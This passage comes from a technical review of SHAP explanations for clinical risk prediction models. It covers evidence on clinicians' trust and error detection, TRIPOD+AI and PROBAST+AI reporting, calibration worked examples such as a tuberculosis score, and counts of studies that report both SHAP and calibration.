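| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 |

With the plot, doctors agree with the model for 16 more patients, but half of the extra agreement is with its mistakes, so the number of correct decisions stays at 76. In general,

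change in correct decisions = p × (rise in following right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in following wrong advice)

where p is the proportion of advice that is right. Here the change is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0. If the doctors reacted to the plot in the same way but the model was right for 90% of patients, correct decisions would rise by 5 percentage points. If it was right for only 60%, they would fall by 10.

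Risk predictions are harder to study than yes-or-no advice, because one patient's outcome rarely shows that the predicted risk was wrong. A patient with a correct predicted risk of 10% may still die. Researchers can instead compare clinicians' decisions with those of an expert panel, or plant errors and count how many the clinicians catch.

### Ratings and preferences

Many evaluations ask clinicians only what they think of an explanation. In a pilot reported in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026), ten clinicians rated SHAP's global plots 4.5 out of 5 and gave 3.1 to LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports average ratings of 3.60 to 4.60 from five clinicians, and warns against taking them as evidence of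 clinical benefit.

Small groups give imprecise results, even about opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a heart rhythm model, but the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 62% to nearly 100%. The cardiologists judged example reports, so their answers do not show whether they would have noticed a wrong prediction.

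Clinicians often prefer SHAP combined with something else when they can choose. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh viewed three maternal health cases and preferred SHAP combined with fuzzy rules (if-then rules with graded categories) in 30 of 42 responses. The split was much closer for the high-risk case, where eight chose the combination and six chose SHAP with a black-box model. The reported p-value below 0.001 probably overstates the evidence because each clinician gave three responses.

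The cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* mostly liked SHAP for a quick overview, though some did not know what a SHAP value was. The interviewees also asked for normal ranges. Eight wanted more than one type of explanation, and one suggested showing SHAP by default and counterfactuals after a click. A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would change the prediction, which a SHAP value does not do.

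Clinicians may prefer an explanation partly because of its format. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students judged explanations from a cancer risk tool. They said they understood and trusted explanations from a simpler method, Occlusion-1, more than those from SHAP. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for whether people saw text or a chart. A study that compares a SHAP chart with a written explanation from another method therefore can't show which method is better.

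*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians on prescribing blood products before surgery. Here too, clinician-friendly explanations scored higher than raw SHAP plots on acceptance, trust and usability, but the paper does not give the size of the differences. None of these measures shows whether the doctors ordered the right blood products, and higher acceptance would be harmful if the model's recommendations were wrong.

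### Trust and agreement

Evidence on whether explanations increase clinicians' trust is mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and seven were about medical images. The review describes only one study as using SHAP. That study, by Martínez-Agüero and colleagues, was about drug-resistant bacteria in intensive care. It found increased trust, but did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

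Clinicians' self-reported trust is also a poor guide to their behavior. Barbu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions with a model's help. Self-reported trust explained at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the model. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that participants valued the explanations and spent more time looking at them, but did not accept significantly more of the system's advice or feel more confident in their decisions. The paper suggests that they used the explanations for reassurance and did not evaluate them as evidence. Scheduling differs from risk prediction, but this experiment shows why researchers need to record decisions as well as opinions.

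Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, examined 31 evaluations of clinical decision support systems. More than 80% used methods that explain a model after training, such as SHAP or image heat maps, and samples typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased trust and diagnostic confidence, but they also often increased mental workload and did not match the way clinicians reason.

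Samples of that size are too small for the outcome that matters most. Suppose a SHAP plot raises the proportion of wrong predictions that clinicians reject from 40% to 60%, which would be a large benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a trial that shows the plot to one group and withholds it from another needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² = 94

decisions about wrong predictions in each group. If each clinician judges five wrong predictions and one clinician's decisions have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the number rises to 169 decisions, or 34 clinicians per group. Showing the same clinicians both versions would reduce that number, but they might remember the cases.

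### Effects on correct decisions

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), an early test of SHAP, found no improvement in how accurately people checked a model's predictions. In the study, 102 students judged whether a model was right to predict that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged each of ten predictions twice, first with the model's confidence score and then with SHAP values as well. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points. SHAP also made no meaningful difference to how much mental effort the students reported.

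In their written reflections, the students cited the people's characteristics most often, followed by the confidence score. Weerts and colleagues found the use of confidence scores worrying because they are often poorly calibrated. Some students used SHAP to question the model. One group mentally raised a low score after seeing that a capital gain had pulled it down, an odd pattern that SHAP's documentation also discusses. The model had only five predictors, all visible on the screen, so SHAP had little to summarise. It might help more with a clinical model that uses 50 blood tests, but the experiment did not test this.

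Explanations of predictions from medical scans have given a similar result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without the model, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map from an explanation method called SmoothGrad. The last increase was not statistically significant. If the experiment had compared only the first and last conditions, the whole 6-point gain could have been attributed to the explanation, although most of it came from the prediction.

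There is some evidence that explanations help less experienced doctors. Rosenbacke's review includes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues with 223 doctors that used marks on chest X-rays as explanations. The marks improved the accuracy of doctors without specialist training in radiology (p = 0.042) but did not significantly improve that of radiologists. The paper's title attributes the benefit to correct advice, so the result does not show that explanations protect doctors from a model's mistakes.

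In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) report the closest clinical test of a method related to SHAP, the Shapley–Taylor index, which assigns contributions to pairs of predictors as well as single ones. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the model's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. The researchers measured error as the average distance from the dose chosen by a panel of three specialists.

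| | Alone | With model's dose | With dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (insulin units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The error was significantly lower with the dose and explanation than without help, but the difference between the last two columns was not significant. All the clinicians completed the rounds in the same order and saw the same cases each time, so practice may explain some of the improvement, even though the rounds were at least a week apart. Accuracy improved significantly only among the four junior clinicians. The senior clinicians became more confident with little change in accuracy, so their confidence was not a good measure of the explanation's value.

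He and colleagues also adjusted the explanations to agree with medical knowledge. One original explanation gave a negative contribution to the combination of less insulin and rising blood glucose, which should call for a higher dose. The researchers added a constraint that made the contribution positive, but this changed only the explanation, not the model that recommended the dose. If the model really did respond in the wrong direction, the constraint removed a useful warning of the fault. The same adjustment could have made the bladder cancer model's response to tumour stage look normal.

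### Wrong advice and wrong explanations

He et al. tested wrong explanations of good advice, rather than faithful explanations of bad advice. For ten cases, they kept the model's recommended dose but shuffled the contributions among the predictors without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. However, the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the loss may reflect clinicians sensibly becoming less confident when they saw an implausible explanation.

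Bad advice is the greater concern with SHAP, because exact SHAP values describe a wrong prediction as faithfully as a right one. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem with 19 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward. The physicians prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. They then saw a safe or deliberately unsafe recommendation from a fictional AI system and could change their prescriptions. Every recommendation came with four explanations, including a display of feature importance, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of any one type.

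The physicians, who wore eye-tracking glasses, looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations) than when it was safe (704). Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference the study was too small to distinguish from chance. The physicians rated the usefulness of explanations in general at 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

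The physicians' final drug doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute and from the safe ones by 0.04. This suggests that the physicians often resisted dangerous advice, although the unsafe doses would also have been further from normal practice. Since all the physicians saw explanations, the experiment cannot show whether they would have resisted as well without them.

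Naiseh and colleagues (also reviewed by Rosenbacke) compared several types of explanation with no explanation in a study of 41 physicians and pharmacists making chemotherapy decisions. Participants were more likely to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. The invented intensive care example shows the same pattern. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study of primary care physicians and laypeople also found that explanations may do more harm than good in some situations. That study used images, so its results may not apply to a SHAP plot of blood tests.

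### Turning SHAP values into text

Language models can turn a list of SHAP values into a paragraph, which many readers find easier to follow. In *CHiRPE* (2026), clinical experts rated symptom-level SHAP plots with short written summaries as the most interpretable. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) tested added text on seven people. Laypeople reported the clearest gain in understanding, while experts preferred brief explanations.

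Text explanations that get better ratings may not lead to better decisions. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. The experiment had no human participants. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and also acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgements about 60 weeks. In every comparison below, the readers had SHAP values, with or without the text.

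| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Repeat of that task | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Repeat, with text about a different week | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| Predict how the forecast changes with new inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
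| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the drop in the last row was statistically significant. Several of the other estimates were too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. In the repeated task, average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 with the correct text, and to 3.90 with text about a different week. Confidence seems to have depended more on having an explanation than on its content.

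To create unreliable forecasts, the researchers replaced the earlier weeks' electricity use with values that were implausibly low for winter or high for summer. The forecasting model used these values, SHAP correctly explained the resulting forecast, and the language model described it fluently. A similar failure could occur in a hospital if someone entered a blood test in the wrong units. When readers saw the language model's text, they were more likely to call any forecast reliable, which made their judgments slightly more accurate for reliable forecasts and less accurate for unreliable ones.

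These results are a reason to test written explanations on clinicians, but they do not show how clinicians would behave. A doctor might notice an impossible potassium level that a language model missed. Both language models are also old, and newer ones may be better at detecting unusual inputs. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the text, so that a fluent explanation does not hide the problem.

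In Barbu and colleagues' chat assistant for a heart disease model, the language model selects which analysis to run but does not receive the results. Fixed templates display the SHAP values, so the language model cannot misreport them. Five people with healthcare backgrounds compared the assistant with a dashboard that had the same explanations. They found the assistant easier to start using, while the dashboard let them see the whole model and one patient's prediction together. All three who gave interviews wanted a combination of the assistant and the dashboard.

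### What users of a surgical risk tool lacked

Interviews with 27 nurses and clinicians who had used CARES-ML suggest that an explanation would solve only part of the problem (Thai, 2026). CARES-ML estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of surgery and of needing more than 24 hours in intensive care. Singapore General Hospital has used it routinely since 2023, and the interviewees had used it at the hospital's clinic for patients awaiting surgery.

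The participants thought the tool was promising for ambiguous cases but added little in routine ones. The risk estimates seemed generic, and staff did not know what to do in response, so using the tool felt like a procedure to complete. The participants also could not see the inputs clearly, lacked evidence that the tool improved patients' outcomes, and had not received consistent training. The interface was fragmented, and staff were unsure who was responsible for acting on the result.

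A SHAP plot could help with the unclear inputs by showing which ones raised a patient's predicted risk. It would not show a nurse whether to book an intensive care bed, or a surgeon which problem to correct before the operation, since SHAP values are not treatment effects. Showing that the plots improve outcomes would require a study of patients. Another chart could also add to staff workload if they already find the interface demanding.

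### Catching errors or lending authority

A SHAP plot can help a clinician catch only some errors. If someone enters a lactate of 20 instead of 2.0, a very large bar for lactate would point her to the mistake. The plot could also remind her that the model's inputs leave out something important, such as a diagnosis made that morning. In both cases, she has information that the model lacks, and the plot helps her see where to use it.

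Other errors can leave the plot looking reasonable, such as class weighting that inflates every risk, or a reversed predictor with only a small bar, as in the bladder cancer model. The doctor may then accept a wrong risk estimate because a familiar risk factor is at the top. She is unlikely to catch these errors at the bedside, so the developer has to find them before she uses the tool.

Current evidence that explanations make clinicians more confident is stronger than the evidence that they help clinicians reject wrong predictions. The best results for accuracy come from junior or non-specialist doctors, who may also be the most easily misled by a bad explanation. But most of the experiments used images, explanation methods other than SHAP, or non-clinicians, so they do not establish that SHAP plots cause harm either.

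A hospital considering SHAP plots could test them on its own staff by randomly assigning clinicians to see predictions with or without the plot. Some cases would contain planted errors, such as a mistyped test result, an inflated risk or a reversed predictor. The hospital would then count separately how often each group followed correct predictions and rejected wrong ones. If the plot helps only with mistyped results, an automatic check for unusual values might work as well and give clinicians less to read.

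## Reporting SHAP with calibration and confidence intervals

TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical risk models, recommends that researchers report a model's performance with confidence intervals. It does not require SHAP or any other explanation of the model's predictions. Studies with SHAP plots must meet the same standard, and their readers also need details about the plots that the guideline does not list.

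### What TRIPOD+AI asks for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced a 2015 checklist that focused on regression models. The new checklist covers both regression and machine learning and has 27 items, divided into 52 parts. It sets a minimum for what to report and does not prescribe how to develop or test a model. A companion document, *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), gives short guidance on each item, and *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a tool to assess how completely a paper follows the checklist.

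| Item | What to report | What the expanded checklist adds |
|---|---|---|
| 12e | Measures and plots used to evaluate performance | Discrimination and calibration, with calibration plots, are the expected minimum |
| 12f, 24 | Any recalibration or other update, and its results | Details of the updated model |
| 13 | Any method for class imbalance, and any recalibration afterwards | These methods make predicted risks too high |
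| 18f | Availability of the analysis code | Software packages and version numbers |
| 22 | The full model, so that others can make predictions for new patients | An equation, code or software |
| 23a | Performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | Smooth calibration curves, decision curves and any stability checks |

Item 12e lists discrimination, calibration and clinical utility only as examples, so the firmer requirement for calibration comes from the expanded checklist. No item mentions the calibration intercept or slope. The stability checks cover performance, the choice of predictors and individual predictions, and researchers have to report only the checks they did.

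A SHAP plot cannot satisfy item 22, because it shows how a model arrived at its predictions for certain patients, but nobody could use it to calculate a new patient's risk.

### Whether the guideline requires explanations

Some papers overstate what TRIPOD+AI requires. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, write that items 12e and 14 "require transparent explanation and fairness evaluation", and they label item 12e "performance + interpretability". The items' wording does not support this. Item 12e begins "Specify all measures and plots used (and their rationale) to evaluate model performance", and item 14 reads "Describe any approaches that were used to address model fairness and their rationale". Neither mentions explanations. Zhang and colleagues also list item 25 under interpretability, but that item is about interpreting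 the study's results in the discussion.

Researchers who mistakenly think a SHAP plot satisfies item 12e might leave out the calibration plot, which the item does cover.

In the same article, Zhang and colleagues correctly say that current guidelines do not focus on interpretability, and they propose three checks. Researchers would confirm that the explanations are clinically coherent, test their stability by repeating SHAP over 1,000 bootstrap samples or several random seeds, and ask whether the leading predictors have a plausible causal role. The stability check is a useful addition, although they set no limit on how much a ranking may change. The causal check is too strict as a pass-or-fail test, because a predictor with no causal role can still improve a prediction, as age does in the blood pressure example.

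### What PROBAST+AI asks about calibration

TRIPOD+AI helps readers see what researchers did, and a companion tool helps them judge whether it was sound. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. One evaluation question asks whether they assessed performance appropriately, with calibration, discrimination and net benefit as examples. Other questions affect how far a reader can trust the calibration results:

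- Did the researchers avoid relying only on apparent performance, which they measure on the same patients they used to develop the model?
- If they used resampling, did they repeat every development step each time?
- If they corrected for class imbalance, did they recalibrate the model and evaluate it in data without the correction?

A study that openly reports calibration measured only on its development data can comply with TRIPOD+AI and still do badly on PROBAST+AI. None of PROBAST+AI's 34 questions is about explanations.

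Zhang and colleagues give an example of class imbalance, a model of *E. coli* infection in intensive care. About 7.9% of patients had the infection, and the developers discarded some of the uninfected patients to balance the training data. Zhang and colleagues say this step produced good calibration. But training on equal groups would normally raise the average predicted risk from 7.9% to about 50%, so a reader should look for a recalibration step before accepting that claim.

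Moons and colleagues also distinguish bias from imprecision. A small sample widens the confidence interval. A flawed evaluation makes the estimate systematically wrong, even if the interval is narrow.

### A reporting procedure

In the steps below, performance results come before the explanation because recalibration can change the SHAP values. The middle column gives the relevant TRIPOD+AI items, and the last column is an addition for studies that use SHAP.

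| Step | TRIPOD+AI | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model version | Full model and any recalibration (12f, 22, 24) | Whether SHAP explains the same version |
| 2. Validation data | Source, numbers of patients and events, validation method (5a, 12c, 21) | Which development steps the validation repeated, if the methods leave this unclear |
| 3. Calibration | Calibration measures and plots, estimates with intervals (12e, 23a) | Intercept and slope, and how the researchers estimated each |
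| 4. Discrimination | Estimate with an interval (12e, 23a) | None |
| 5. Clinical utility | Given as an example (12e) | Net benefit at the threshold for a real decision |
| 6. SHAP method | Package versions and code (18f) | Explainer, background data and output scale |
| 7. SHAP results | None | Patients explained, baseline, signed effects and stability |

Most of the SHAP details are therefore voluntary. The package version is an exception, because the expanded checklist includes reporting every package needed to reproduce the findings.

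Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) follow most of this procedure in *Interpretable machine learning for self-reported reduced uncorrected visual acuity in school students*. They used a questionnaire to predict which of 7,118 students at seven Chinese schools would report poor eyesight without glasses. For each school, they developed a model on the other six and tested it on that school.

The calibration intercept, estimated with the slope fixed at 1, was −0.035 (−0.085 to 0.015). The slope, estimated in a separate regression, was 1.077 (1.002 to 1.153). Both are close to ideal, but calibration was worse within each type of school. In the vocational school, the average predicted risk was about 65%, while 59% of students reported poor eyesight. In the senior high schools, the average predicted risk was about 68%, and 72% reported it. These errors partly cancelled in the overall intercept, which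 is a good reason to follow item 23a and report results for subgroups.

The overall AUC was 0.706 (0.694 to 0.718), higher than in any single school (range 0.625 to 0.701). Pooling the schools probably made the ranking easier because older students reported poor eyesight more often. Li and colleagues state that the interval treats the seven schools as fixed, so it does not show how much the AUC might differ in another school.

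They also calculated net benefit. At a threshold of 40%, it was 0.336 per student with the model and 0.309 if every student had an eye examination. The difference is equivalent to correctly identifying 2.7 more students per 100 with no extra unnecessary examinations. The threshold was illustrative and students reported the outcome themselves, so the result does not show that a school should use the model.

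Li and colleagues used SHAP to explain predictions for 500 randomly chosen students against a background sample of 100. They calculated the contributions in log-odds and included the recalibration step, which left the probabilities unchanged. For one primary-school student, they report a baseline of 0.336 (a probability of 58.3%) and confirm that the baseline and contributions add up to the log-odds of the predicted probability, 33.9%. The same check would have exposed the mismatched explanations in the kidney injury and blood clot applications.

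Their beeswarm plot is less informative because its colours show whether each contribution is positive or negative, which the dot's position already shows. Colouring the dots by the predictor's value would have shown whether a later school year raised or lowered the prediction. For predictors without a natural order, such as which parents have myopia, the SHAP values for each category would show which categories raised or lowered it.

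SHAP results also need a measure of stability. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* gives 95% bootstrap intervals for global SHAP importance, but few readers could interpret them without knowing whether the model was refitted on each bootstrap sample.

All the SHAP settings fit into a few sentences. For an intensive care model, they might read:

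> The SHAP values are for the recalibrated model, in log-odds. They come from TreeSHAP (shap 0.52.0, marginal values) and cover all 1,200 validation patients. The background is a random sample of 400 development patients. The 95% intervals come from 500 bootstrap samples of the development patients, with the model refitted and recalibrated in each.

### A tuberculosis score with a wide slope interval

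TB-CAST is a points score that estimates the risk that adults about to start treatment for tuberculosis of the lungs will still have live bacteria in their sputum after two months. Miulescu, Grecu and colleagues (2026), in *New Strategies in Tuberculosis Prediction*, developed it on 155 patients at a Romanian hospital, 62 of whom were still positive at two months. Patients get points for a high total white blood cell (leukocyte) count, a high count of monocytes (one type of white blood cell), a high RDW-SD (a measure of how much red blood cells vary in size) and certain findings on chest images.

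The AUC fell as the validation became stricter:

| Validation | AUC |
|---|---|
| Same patients as development | 0.825 |
| Bootstrap correction, with predictors already chosen | 0.786 |
| Cross-validation, with predictors already chosen | 0.74 |
| Cross-validation that also repeats the choice of predictors | 0.70 |

Miulescu and colleagues treat the last figure as their main result. Their calibration results come from cross-validation done after they had chosen the predictors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. They also averaged each patient's ten cross-validated risks before measuring calibration. Averaging makes predictions less extreme, so the calibration slope for a single version of the score could be lower than the one they report.

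The Brier score was 0.200 (0.166 to 0.237), modestly better than the 0.240 that would result from giving every patient the average risk of 40%. The calibration intercept was 0.00 (−0.40 to 0.40), but a value near 0 was almost certain because the researchers kept the proportion of positive patients about the same in every fold. The intercept therefore gives little evidence about whether the risks would be right in another hospital. The slope was 0.74 (0.45 to 1.12), which suggests that the risks are too extreme, although the interval includes the ideal value of 1.

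#### Two versions of the model

The waterfall plot explains the regression model from before the researchers rounded its coefficients to whole points, not the resulting points score. The researchers published both versions in full, in line with item 22, so a reader can compare them.

Take a patient with high leukocytes, monocytes and RDW-SD and more than two cavities in the lungs, the largest over 25 mm, with a mixed pattern on the chest image. The regression gives

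log-odds = −1.834 + 0.718 + 0.447 + 1.114 + 0.614 = 1.06

which is a risk of 74%. The same patient has 5 points, and the score gives

log-odds = −2.468 + 0.829 × 5 = 1.68

which is a risk of 84%. Rounding explains only part of the gap. The researchers awarded one point for every 0.5 of log-odds in the regression, which shrinks its coefficients. When they converted points back into risks, each point added 0.83. A clinician who uses the scorecard would therefore see a more extreme risk than the one at the end of the waterfall plot.

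The score could easily have its own waterfall plot. Each bar would be 0.83 times the difference between the patient's points for a predictor and the background average for that predictor.

#### What the slope means for the bars

The calibration slope of 0.74 applies to the score's risks, so it would also apply to this second plot. The next table multiplies the bars for the patient with 5 points by the slope, as logistic recalibration would. It assumes that half of the background patients have high leukocyte counts and that the baseline stays at a log-odds of −0.4, or a 40% risk.

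| Slope | Leukocyte bar | Sum of all bars | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no recalibration) | +0.41 | +2.08 | 84% |
| 0.74 (estimate) | +0.31 | +1.54 | 76% |
| 0.45 (lower limit) | +0.19 | +0.93 | 63% |
| 1.12 (upper limit) | +0.46 | +2.33 | 87% |

The data are compatible with bars from less than half to slightly more than the length shown in the plot. A reader can rely on the bars' signs and order within this one fitted score, but should give little weight to their exact lengths. Risks of 63% and 87% could lead to different decisions about how closely to monitor the patient.

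The slope interval does not cover uncertainty about which predictors belong in the score. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure, they selected leukocytes in 94% of the training folds, RDW-SD in 70% and monocytes in 40%. Most of the redeveloped scores would therefore have no bar for monocytes in a SHAP plot.

The cut-off for high leukocytes also moved, from 9,380 per microlitre in the published score to 9,050 or lower in at least half of the folds when the model was refitted with the same predictors. A patient with a count of 9,200 has a negative leukocyte bar in the published model but would have a positive one in at least half of the refitted models.

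Miulescu and colleagues give the SHAP version (0.52.0) and the scale of the waterfall plot, but they do not name the explainer or the background data in their methods. They say that SHAP describes the fitted model and does not validate the score or show that it would work elsewhere. They are right, and the calibration results beside the plots show why this matters.

### Good discrimination with doubtful risks

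The pelvic organ prolapse study has higher AUCs than the tuberculosis score, but its predicted risks are harder to trust. *Individualized Prediction of Recurrence Following Uterine-Preserving Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* covers 277 women and three outcomes: symptoms of prolapse, prolapse on examination, and a composite of these two and repeat surgery. The table shows the models the researchers explained with SHAP.

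| Outcome | Model | AUC (interval) | Intercept | Slope | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Random forest | 0.896 (0.836–0.945) | 1.34 | 3.03 | 0.080 |
| Examination | LightGBM | 0.880 (0.805–0.947) | −3.59 | 1.31 | 0.053 |
| Composite | LightGBM | 0.879 (0.821–0.928) | −3.44 | 1.85 | 0.093 |

The article reports confidence intervals for the AUCs and Brier scores, but not for the calibration intercepts and slopes. Only 24 women had prolapse on examination, so the intercepts and slopes could be very imprecise.

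The intercept of −3.59 is also hard to reconcile with the Brier score of 0.053. If the intercept has its usual meaning, a woman with a true risk of 9% would get a predicted risk of about 78%. Errors that large across most of the women would produce a much higher Brier score, yet the reported score is better than the roughly 0.08 that would result from giving everyone the average risk. The researchers may have estimated the intercept and slope together, which changes what the intercept means, or corrected each measure for overfitting separately, so that the corrected figures do not describe any single set of predictions. Either way, the article's table does not give enough information to recalibrate the models.

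The study's logistic regressions have a more familiar problem. The researchers seem to have used balanced class weights, but their description of the models does not mention them. The intercepts for the three outcomes were −1.76, −2.25 and −1.54, close to the −1.87, −2.32 and −1.58 expected with balanced weights. Item 13 is meant to ensure that readers do not have to infer this.

The captions of all three beeswarm plots describe the SHAP values as effects on the predicted probability, but the LightGBM values are almost certainly in log-odds. In the LightGBM model for prolapse on examination, the leading predictor has a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.109, which is impossible on the probability scale. The leading predictor in the random forest has a value of 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. A reader who trusted the captions would think the LightGBM predictor had 33 times the effect of the random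 forest predictor. Near the average risk of 13%, 3.4 percentage points is about 0.3 in log-odds, so the real ratio is closer to 4.

SHAP was useful in showing that the leading predictor in the composite model was the length of the operation, which nobody knows when a woman is deciding whether to have surgery. If clinicians used the model for counselling before surgery, it would therefore not meet the PROBAST+AI criterion that every predictor be available when the model is used.

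### An appraisal list

Reviewers can ask for everything in this list. A clinician with less time could start with the model version, the calibration results and the output scale, because an error in any of these can make a plot misleading for every patient.

| If this is missing | It could hide |
|---|---|
| Model version explained | SHAP values that add up to a different risk from the one on the screen |
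| Development steps repeated in validation | Overfitting from choosing predictors on all the patients |
| Calibration intercept and curve | Risks that are too high for nearly everyone, for example after class weighting |
| Intervals for the intercept and slope | Bars that should be half as long |
| Calibration in subgroups | Opposite errors that cancel in the overall result |
| Interval for the AUC | Discrimination no better than chance |
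| Net benefit at a relevant threshold | A model no more useful than treating everyone |
| Time when each predictor becomes known | A leading predictor that is unavailable at the moment of decision |
| Explainer and software version | A change in the SHAP values that comes from the method |
| Background data | A comparison with the wrong patients |
| Output scale | Log-odds that readers mistake for probabilities |
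| Number and source of patients explained | A ranking that reflects a few unusual patients |
| SHAP values plotted against predictor values | A reversed predictor, such as tumour stage in the bladder cancer model |
| Stability after refitting | A prominent bar that most refitted models would not have |

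## How often published studies report SHAP with calibration

The tuberculosis score and the school eyesight model both come with SHAP results and a confidence interval for the calibration slope, but two examples don't show how common this is. To find out, reviewers have to record whether each study in a set reports both. Most reviews give separate totals for explanations and calibration, which don't show how much the two groups overlap. If 50 of 100 studies use SHAP and 50 report calibration, anywhere from 0 to 50 could do both.

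Few studies may report both SHAP and calibration simply because few use SHAP. If 5 of 100 studies use SHAP and all 5 report calibration, only 5% of all studies report both, but 100% of those that use SHAP report calibration. Anyone who calls the combination rare therefore needs to specify whether they mean among all studies or among those that use SHAP.

### A joint count for amyloid heart disease

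Jamileh, Elmewafy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis of Transthyretin Amyloid Cardiomyopathy*, reviewed models that detect a disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle. They searched up to August 2026 and included 28 reports. Their tables describe the explanation method, calibration and performance in each report, so a reader can count the combinations:

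| Reported | Reports (of 28) |
|---|---|
| SHAP or other Shapley values | 3 |
| Calibration | 2 |
| Confidence interval for an AUC | 9 |
| SHAP and calibration | 1 |
| All three | 1 |

The report with all three is by Nizam and colleagues, who combined heart scans and electrocardiograms to screen patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. Their model had an AUC of 0.85 (0.74 to 0.93), and they assessed calibration with a reliability diagram (calibration curve) and a Brier score of 0.081. The published sensitivity, specificity and negative predictive value imply that about 11% of the test patients had the disease they were screened for. Predicting that average risk for every patient would give a Brier score of about 0.10, only slightly worse than the model's. Jamileh and colleagues list no interval for the Brier score.

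The other two reports with SHAP have no calibration results. Ramos-Polo and colleagues used XGBoost on 124 patients, 95 of whom had the disease. A model developed on a group with so many ill patients would probably greatly overestimate risk in an ordinary heart clinic, so calibration matters a great deal here.

Hong and colleagues report an AUC of 0.94, with an interval of 0.93 to 0.95, from only 50 patients, 15 of whom had this form of the disease. A standard formula gives an interval from about 0.85 to nearly 1 for a sample of that size. The published interval probably describes the average over 100 random splits of the same 50 patients. Counting papers that report an interval therefore overstates how many report a useful one.

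Only one of the 28 reports (about 4%) included both SHAP and calibration, but only three used SHAP at all. Most of the models took images or electrocardiograms as input, and researchers usually explain such models with heat maps instead. Three reports are too few to estimate how often studies that use SHAP also report calibration.

### Working out the overlap for sepsis

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for adults in intensive care with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. This field is much closer to the examples in earlier sections, and the search ran up to April 2026. Of the 75 studies, 64 explained their models in some way and 38 reported calibration. The article does not give the number that did both, but from these totals it must be between 27 and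 38.

The overlap cannot exceed 38, because only 38 studies reported calibration. It is smallest if all 11 studies without an explanation reported calibration, which leaves 38 − 11 = 27 among the explained ones. As a formula,

smallest overlap = explained + calibrated − all studies = 64 + 38 − 75 = 27

Applying the same reasoning to each outcome narrows the range slightly. The last column of the table gives the possible overlap.

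| Outcome | Studies | Explained | Calibration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 20 | 15 | 12 | 7–12 |
| Death in intensive care | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Death within 28 days | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Death within 30 days | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4–5 |
| Early death | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
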